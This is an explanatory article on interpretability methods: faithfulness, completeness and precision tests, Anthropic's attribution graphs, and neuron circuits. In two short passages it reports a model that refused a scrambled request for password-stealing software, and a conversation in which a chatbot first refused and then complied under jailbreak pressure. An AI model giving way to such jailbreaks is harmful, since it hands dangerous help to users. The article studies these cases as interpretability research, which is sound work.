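# Explaining language model outputs by neurons: sufficient activation conditions and attribution graphs

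## What is explained, and how an explanation is judged

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and continues the text with one of the high-scoring tokens. Interpretability researchers try to find out why a particular token scored highest, and one family of methods explains this in terms of units inside the model. Some of these methods produce a graph that estimates how much each active unit contributed to the token and to the other units. Others search for a short list of activation conditions that, if imposed, keep the token fixed when the prompt changes. Both kinds of explanation are causal claims, and researchers have several ways to test them. The tests have similar names but measure different things, so an explanation can get a perfect score on one and fail another.

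### Neurons and features

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a vector of some thousands of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of attention heads that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and then into probabilities.

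The MLP block maps the vector it reads to a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector just before the projection back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this location matters because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single coordinates there but not after the projection.

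A single neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as legal citations, Korean text and the letter q. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so several can share a neuron and seldom interfere with each other. A concept is then a pattern spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This is why researchers are interested in features. A feature is a unit of a second, separately trained model, which re-expresses the activations through a large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each unit will stand for one concept. One source of features is a transcoder, a sparse model that imitates what an MLP block computes. The second model only approximates the first, so an explanation in features has an error term that an explanation in neurons doesn't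 have. Where the difference is unimportant, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

### Clamping, ablation and attribution

Clamping a unit means fixing its activation at a chosen value while the rest of the model runs as usual. The standard notation is do(h = a), where h is the unit and a is the value.

Ablation clamps a unit at a value meant to carry no information about the behaviour under study. The simplest choice is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on a unit's average level, and used the average over a reference set of prompts instead. Using the average removes only the information that varies across the reference set. A third choice is the unit's value on another prompt, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024)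 generally recommends because it allows narrow questions. For example, replacing values from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with values from "The Louvre is in" locates the units that deal with the landmark, while units that respond to English, or to a statement about a place, keep their values.

The direct way to measure a unit's effect is to change that unit alone and compare the outputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component e as

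S(e) = Y(x, value of e on x′) − Y(x, value of e on x)

where x is the prompt, x′ a corrupted version of it, and Y some measure of the output, such as a difference between two logits. This needs a fresh run of the model for every component. Attribution is the cheap substitute: an estimate of how much a unit's activation contributed to a logit, or to another unit. The plainest version multiplies the activation by the gradient, that is, by the rate at which the logit would change if the activation moved slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives this for all units at once. An attribution graph collects the estimates for one prompt, with units as nodes and contributions as weights on the edges. A circuit is a stronger claim. It picks out a small part of the model's computation as the part that produces the behaviour.

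### Three tests

One test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and M∖C the rest of the model. Let m be the measure of the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts, so that m(C) is its value when only C survives and m(∅) its value when every unit has gone. Arora and colleagues define

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone produces as much of the behaviour as the whole model, and 0 means it produces no more than a model with all its components removed.

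The opposite test removes the circuit and keeps the rest:

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

The best completeness score is 0, which means that the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, so nothing outside the circuit can produce it. Completeness therefore tests whether the circuit as a whole is necessary, but a score of 0 doesn't show that any one member was needed.

The third test belongs to sufficient sets. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, describe an explanation as a set r of predicates, each of which says that one unit has one stated activation value. They clamp the units at those values, alter the prompt x by deleting or replacing words, and count how often the output survives. With f for the token that the model produces and x′ for a randomly altered prompt,

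Precision(r, x) = P[ f(x′ | do(r)) = f(x) ]

The set is sufficient if its precision reaches a threshold chosen beforehand, say 0.9.

Faithfulness and precision are often confused because both seem to test sufficiency. Faithfulness is measured by keeping the original prompt and ablating the rest of the model, whereas precision is measured by changing the prompt and letting the rest of the model respond to it. Suppose unit A promotes a token and unit B blocks it, but B is inactive on the original prompt. Setting B to zero then changes nothing, so A alone has faithfulness 1. If A is clamped and one in five altered prompts activates B, however, the precision is only 0.8. Precision can also be higher than faithfulness. Suppose the token needs both A and a unit D that is active on any English text. Changing a word or two leaves the text English, so clamping A alone always preserves the output and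 the precision is 1. But setting everything except A to zero also turns off D, so the model no longer produces the token and faithfulness is 0. If the ablated units were set to their averages over English prompts instead, D would keep its usual value and faithfulness would be 1.

So a faithfulness figure means little without the details of the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any such figure: how finely the model is divided, whether nodes or connections are ablated, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the replacement, and whether the circuit or its complement is the target. Some of these choices matter a great deal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points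 higher than keeping only the connections the discovery method had selected. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that swapping in values from other prompts made good scores much easier to get than mean ablation did, and that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. It also reports that, in the reverse test, ablating the claimed parts destroyed performance.

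### An output with two sufficient causes

The tests are easiest to tell apart on an example small enough to work by hand. Take an invented model with two units, h1 and h2, neither of which goes below zero. A certain token appears whenever h1 + h2 is at least 1, and on the prompt in question both units equal 1. One way to build this is to give the token the logit

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The logit rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1, and the token appears when y = 1. If the units can only be on or off this is an OR gate, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the same expression to show how OR gates can arise in a network.

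The scores that attribution gives the two units depend on the method. At the actual activations the sum is 2, well past the threshold, so a slight change in either unit does not affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and activation times gradient gives both units a score of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses nearly the same two-input network to illustrate this problem with gradients. It proposes comparing the activations with a reference state and requiring the contributions to add up to the whole change in the output. With both units at zero as the reference, the output has risen by 1 and each unit gets 0.5. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient while the activations grow from the reference to their actual values, give the same scores. As both units grow together, the logit rises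 for the first half of the way and is flat for the second, so each unit gets 0.5. Both units have to grow together, because if h1 grows alone while h2 stays at 1, the logit does not change and h1's score is zero again.

An even split is a fair description, since nothing distinguishes the units. But removing h1 leaves the output unchanged, whereas a share of 0.5 suggests that the output would halve. The share also doesn't show that h1 alone would have been enough. Yu and colleagues make the general point that high attribution guarantees neither necessity nor sufficiency.

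The scores below use zero ablation, and y measures the behaviour. To calculate precision, we assume that on altered prompts each of the two units is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other.

| Units in the explanation | Faithfulness (best: 1) | Completeness (best: 0) | Precision when clamped at 1 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
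| none | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Either unit alone is perfectly faithful and perfectly precise but has the worst possible completeness, because the other unit still produces the token when the first is removed. This leaves two equally small sufficient sets and no reason to prefer one. Only the pair passes all three tests. This agrees with the expectation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, while one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. The last row shows that the baseline for precision here is 0.75, because three in four altered prompts give the token with no clamp at all. Mean ablation would have been a poor choice for this example. Each unit averages 0.5, so the two averages sum to 1, the token still appears with everything ablated, and both formulas give zero divided by zero.

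If the threshold is 2 instead of 1, the token needs both units, so h1 alone is now complete but not faithful. Ablating h1 destroys the output, which gives h1 a completeness of 0, the best score. It is not faithful because the token can't appear without h2. Its precision is one half because h2 is active half the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove the general result for circuits made of logic gates. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every input to each AND gate and any one input to each OR gate. For the smallest circuit with the best completeness, the roles of AND and OR are reversed. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore keep only one input to each OR gate, and which one it keeps may differ from run to run.

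Real models can contain backup components. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified a few Name Mover Heads that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all of these heads at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else or very little, took over the copying. Their final circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness barely distinguishes the two circuits here.

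They introduced completeness for this reason, in a stricter form than the formula above. The circuit and the full model must stay similar after any subset of the circuit is removed, not just the whole circuit. There are far too many subsets to test them all. Tests on random subsets found no problem, but a greedy search for bad ones found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference, so even the larger circuit had missed something.

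Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. On a simple counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and by that standard neither h1 nor h2 causes anything. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this view and misses the same causes, because its standard experiment changes one component at a time and looks for a difference. In practice, redundancy tends to be only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution, and the missing 30% is usually large enough to notice.

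### Stability and conciseness

Suppose a harmless phrase added to the front of the prompt moves h2 from 1 to 1.01. The attributions, by integrated gradients from zero, go from 0.5 each to about 0.4975 for h1 and 0.5025 for h2, which is too small a change to count as a different explanation. But a search that goes through the units in order of attribution and stops at the first sufficient set now returns h2 instead of h1. It returned h1 before because the two were tied and h1 came first in the list.

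The usual measure of such changes is the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of shared members divided by the number of all members of either set. The Jaccard distance is 1 − J(A, B). Two sets of ten units that share eight have twelve members between them, hence an index of 0.67 and a distance of 0.33. For the sets {h1} and {h2} the index is 0 and the distance is 1, the largest possible, after a change of one per cent in one activation. An explanation that listed both units would have had a distance of 0, at the cost of one more unit. Very short explanations are exposed to this in general, since with one member there is no room for partial overlap.

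Stability is still desirable. An explanation that changes when someone adds "in fact" to the prompt is hard to use for predicting the next case, and anyone who wants to monitor or steer a model through certain units needs those units to matter on later prompts too. Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate from a finite sample of prompts, with particular settings, and so should come with some indication of how much it would vary. Faithfulness, sufficiency and sparsity don't measure this variation, because each is computed on one finished circuit and not on the others that the same procedure might have returned.

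Conciseness, meaning how few units, edges or groups an explanation needs, matters mostly for the reader's sake. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit of neurons still has too many members for a person to interpret easily. A short explanation also excludes more units and has room for fewer irrelevant ones. "As short as possible" can mean two things. Yu and colleagues look for the sufficient set with the fewest members, which in the example is one unit. Wang and colleagues require only that each member make a difference once some other members are removed. By that standard, the pair contains nothing superfluous, because the output depends on h1 once h2 is removed, even though the pair is twice the size of the smallest sufficient set.

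Neither stability nor shortness shows that an explanation is true. A procedure that returns the same two units for every prompt has a Jaccard distance of 0 but explains nothing. A more realistic example is a search that always breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered unit. It would return h1 on every version of the prompt on which the units tie, so its explanation would be stable and as short as possible but would always omit h2. Instability is also weak evidence that an explanation is false, because {h1} and {h2} describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found circuits in real models that differed in structure but carried out the same computation.

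A short explanation can have a precision of 1 and still name a unit that had no part in producing the token. Suppose there is a third unit, k, which is inactive on the original prompt and adds a tenth of its activation to the sum. Clamping k at 10 adds 1 to the sum, which is enough to produce the token whatever the other units do, so the condition "k = 10" is sufficient, with a precision of 1 and a size of 1. The definition of a predicate allows this because it doesn't require the stated value to be one that the unit took on the prompt, or ever takes. The other two tests, with k at its natural value of zero, give it the lowest possible scores, because keeping only k doesn't produce the token and ablating it has no effect.

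## Anthropic's attribution graphs built from learned features

The best-known attribution graphs come from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse model to replace the MLP blocks of a language model. They then traced how the sparse model's features affect each other and the output, one prompt at a time. They used the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Haiku at length.

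### Replacing the MLP blocks

An ordinary transcoder reads what one MLP block reads and predicts what that block writes. In a cross-layer transcoder each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the predicted output of the MLP block there and of every later block. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU[E(ℓ) x(ℓ)]

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations in that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction of the block's true output y(ℓ). E(ℓ) contains the weights with which the features read from the residual stream, and D(k→ℓ) contains the weights with which the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

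Training minimises the squared difference between y(ℓ) and ŷ(ℓ), summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty passes each activation, scaled by the size of the feature's writing weights, through a tanh function. Because tanh levels off, making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty, so the penalty mostly reduces the number of active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised prediction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

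Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in the graphs. Language models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every step becomes a node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph merged them into features in layer 1, and the average path was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Merging can also hide real structure. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits it.

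Cross-layer transcoders also require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. They note that the rest of the method works with per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons, and Arora and colleagues later built graphs from neurons.

The replacement model uses the trained transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks, while the attention blocks run as before. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded easy tokens by including only prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate across layers, because each layer's features read a residual stream already changed by earlier mispredictions,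 and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

### One prompt, one graph

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it cannot reliably explain why the original produced a given token. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one) and its normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token position, they add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. With these error terms, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

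The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The outputs would match even with a useless transcoder, because the error terms correct whatever it gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

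Freezing attention and normalisation has another purpose. They are the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next, since the transcoder has already replaced the MLP blocks. Once they are constants, the value a feature computes before its threshold (its pre-activation) is a plain weighted sum of earlier activations. The weights of that sum give the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most probable output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has weight

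A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, d(s,ℓ) the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e(t) the vector with which t reads. The sum runs over all layers from that of s to the last one before t. J(ℓ→t) is the linear map that carries a vector from the position of s at layer ℓ to the position of t. It adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s and t sit at the same position and no head is involved, J changes nothing, and w is just the dot product of what s writes with what t reads.

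This is again activation times gradient, but nothing nonlinear lies between the two units, so the estimate of the direct effect is exact for the frozen model. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation. In an invented example, a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4 and weight 0.5 into a feature that promotes tokens beginning with D, so the edge between them is 2. If all other edges into the second feature sum to 1, its pre-activation is 3, and the "Digital" feature contributes two thirds of it. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where an error came from.

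### Pruning, scoring and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge weight by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, a single formula gives the influence between every pair of nodes:

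B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Anthropic's researchers then keep the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the influence on the output. Among the connections between those nodes, they keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Measuring what pruning loses requires a score for the graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) briefly defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use. The replacement score is the share of end-to-end paths that run from the prompt to the output through features alone, rather than starting at an error node. The second score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. Ameisen and colleagues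 call it completeness, but it doesn't involve ablation or removing a circuit, so "input coverage" is a safer name. Input coverage gives more partial credit than the replacement score. In a chain of three steps where errors supply a tenth of the input at each step, input coverage is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

On one prompt that was taken from a patent text and ends in "telephone", the cross-layer graph had an input coverage of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph had 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer graph had nearly the same coverage but a much lower replacement score, as one would expect if its chains are longer, since each extra step can introduce error.

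When they score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. In general, cutting the nodes by a factor of ten lowers input coverage by about 20%. For a prompt that asks for the abbreviation of "The International Advanced Security Group", they report these values:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Input coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
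| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

This graph is small. Many have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning, so the last step is to group nodes by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt it only matters that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. ADAG, a later method for graphs of neurons, addresses this problem.

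The scores above apply to the larger graphs, not to the grouped diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose not to measure the diagrams because these often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". They also leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic suits the method because one can plot a feature's activity on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and described each feature by its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

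The graph has parallel paths. For each number, some features respond to its last digit, some to the exact number and some to its rough size. In the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that is active when both hold, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths combine the rough sizes into an estimate of the total, with features for sums around 92. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

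The features in the middle, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, recognise particular combinations of numbers. They are necessary because no feature can detect a general sum in one step. A feature that reads both numbers computes one contribution from each, adds them, and fires if the total, its pre-activation, is positive. Suppose a feature should fire for a sum of 5, and so for both 1+4 and 2+3. Its pre-activations for these two pairs add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four contributions are involved. If the first two pre-activations are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6.

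To test this account, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of the total mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Haiku could have reached 98 by adding 9 to itself to get a last digit of 8 and keeping the tens digit from the other path, but the same explanation predicts 92 when the "ends in 9" features are reversed, and Haiku answered 91. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the estimate and left the last-digit path alone. The two paths are therefore separable, as the graph implies, though the graph doesn't predict which number the model will give after a reversal.

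Labels are a weak point even here. The researchers at first relied on example texts alone and mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one for sums ending in 5. They expect mislabeling to be worse for features such as those about refusing requests, where nobody can plot all the possible inputs.

### What the interventions test

The graph describes the local replacement model, and only experiments on the original model can show whether the two models work the same way. These experiments change the activations of some features in the original model, then compare the effects on later features and the output with the graph's predictions. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its vector at every layer would count its effect twice wherever an earlier write already causes a later one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute the changed MLP outputs once, hold them at those values up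 to a chosen layer, and let the model run from there. They keep attention patterns frozen throughout.

Anthropic's researchers point out that this design nearly guarantees part of the confirmation. Suppose that in the graph A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. With attention frozen, A acts on B through fixed linear weights, so suppressing A will almost certainly suppress B. The prediction can realistically fail only at C or the token. The researchers also tried several end layers for each group of features and reported the one with the largest effect on the output, which favours a positive result.

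The strength of an intervention also affects what it can show. Setting features to zero often didn't change the output, so the researchers usually set them to the negative of their original value, and for one group in the acronym example to minus five times the original. A transcoder feature is never negative in normal operation, so a strong response to such a test shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not that the feature was necessary for the output. The researchers suspect that setting features to zero is too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest still works without them.

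Two broader measurements don't depend on a choice of example. On 20 prompts, Anthropic's researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph assigns. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. Influence through the whole graph also predicted the effect on the output better than the direct edge to the output or the feature's activation did. The researchers then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the gap grew with every further layer. It is therefore reasonably safe to rely on a link across a few layers, but a long chain needs to be tested separately.

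All these experiments keep the prompt as it is, so they leave precision unmeasured.

### Where the graphs fail

In the companion paper, the team that built the tool wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That figure is their own judgement. The published examples come from that quarter, and the failures on the other prompts have identifiable causes.

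Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The likely mechanism is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Haiku's graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It does not show how the model singled out 1945, because that happens in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless on such prompts.

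Error nodes also stop the trace. When the researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused. Nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructs such unusual input poorly.

Inhibition is harder to see, because the graph contains only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known names. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph has no nodes for them. The same problem occurs in the OR gate y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). If h1 and h2 both equal 1, the ReLU unit is inactive, so a graph of active units omits the only connection between h1, h2 and the output. A researcher who suspects that a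 particular inactive feature matters can add it by hand, and comparing prompts helps to find candidates. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active for at least one of the two. Researchers need some such hint because tens of millions of features are inactive.

The graphs are large partly because their features are too specific. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even more specialised features. This also makes explanations less stable, because one that lists single features has to change somewhere across the twelve prompts, even if the model does much the same thing each time. Grouping features by hand hides these differences, but someone has to judge which features belong together.

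Long prompts make all of this worse. Around a hundred features are active at each token, so the number of nodes grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of that length.

A more general worry is that the transcoder may reach the right output by a different route from the original model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind repeated and extended the work on open models. They give the example of addition. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, a pattern that emerges when many sums are considered together. The attribution graphs show lookup-table features instead. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, not geometry, so they may split one smooth structure into many separate pieces. Goodfire, an interpretability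 company, studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. Its transcoder produced readable features, many of them tied to a narrow range of years, and one that promotes even outputs after odd inputs, which does not help with the task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* presents the results as support for the method, but also as a hint that sparse models may break a mechanism into different parts.

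### The public library

Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote a public version of the method. Anthropic announced it in May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which presents first results on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later release, which a third party uploaded to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page from its own copy of the code, lists transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

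The user chooses a model and a set of ready-made transcoders and supplies a prompt. The library traces back from the most probable next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten. It returns the full graph, prunes it with the algorithm described above, and opens it in a browser, where the user can label and group the nodes. The user can also set any feature to a new value and rerun the model. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they belong to, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk until they are used. The smallest set-up fits on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory. People can also use the tool on the website Neuronpedia without writing code, and the site's users had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time of the report by Lindsey and colleagues.

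Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the library on a question from the companion paper. Gemma-2-2b completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin", at a probability of 44%. The graph contains a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. The graph for a matching prompt about Oakland has California features in the same role. In layers 16 to 21, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely completion at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

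The experiment shows that this group of features can determine which capital the model names, but not how much the original answer depended on them, because the features were set to values far outside their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The output may therefore have two partly redundant causes, and setting one to an extreme value can't show what the model would have output without it.

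### Which limits have eased

Researchers have made progress on attention. An attention pattern depends on pairs of vectors, one at the position that reads and one at the position it reads from, so researchers can attribute it to pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues sketched this idea earlier but noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Kamath and colleagues that adds attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that traces attention along with features.

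Error nodes have been harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and found that cross-layer ones gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. They also tried training the transcoders directly to reproduce the model's output probabilities. This narrowed the gap to the original's probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20 on their measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Evidently a replacement model can imitate the output better without giving a better graph. They recommend training with five to ten times more active features than one finally wants, then pruning. They also report that errors still block the important paths in many graphs.

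The same group lists inhibition among the open questions, along with how to merge the graphs of many prompts into one general account.

For long prompts, Der and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream averaged over each turn of a conversation. These autoencoders reconstruct an activation vector instead of imitating an MLP block. Averaging cancels what varies from word to word and keeps what persists, such as the topic or tone. Each node then represents a feature in one turn rather than at one token. With four layers and 128 features per layer, a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens in total has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000.

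They tried this on a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot refused, then complied, and finally repeated itself. The graph for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, which pruning reduced to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these they picked out a chain that runs from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through one for jailbreak prompts, to one for repetitive text. With per-token features, the trace led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead. The contrast is striking, but it rests on a single conversation and on manual selection.

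The larger tests are less favourable to averaging. Der and colleagues intervened 36,000 times on the strongest edges of graphs from 300 conversations. The predicted direction of the effect was almost always right, but the size of the effect matched the edge weight less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and the agreement declined from two turns to six. Turn-averaged graphs also had the lowest input coverage and the lowest replacement scores. Another test used eight questions, each about one paragraph of a twelve-paragraph system prompt. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and per-token features did about as well.

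Averaging features over each turn makes the graph of a long conversation small enough to read, but the graph is somewhat less accurate and loses information about individual words. When Der and colleagues used turn-averaged features to reconstruct single tokens, the normalised error was 1.8, worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero every time. This kind of graph still cannot explain an output that depends on one word in a long prompt.

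## Attribution graphs built from the model's own neurons

The transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs take a lot of compute to train, and whatever they fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an error node, where the trace stops. Graphs built from the model's own neurons avoid both problems. Researchers rarely built them because they expected each concept to be spread over so many neurons that the circuits would be huge. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford University, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of learned features. They had to read the neurons at the right point in the MLP block and use a different attribution method to get this result.

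### Where to read the MLP block

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test because there are only two candidate answers and one word decides between them. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, which has four kinds of sentence:

| Task | Prompt and correct verb | Changed prompt and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
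| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

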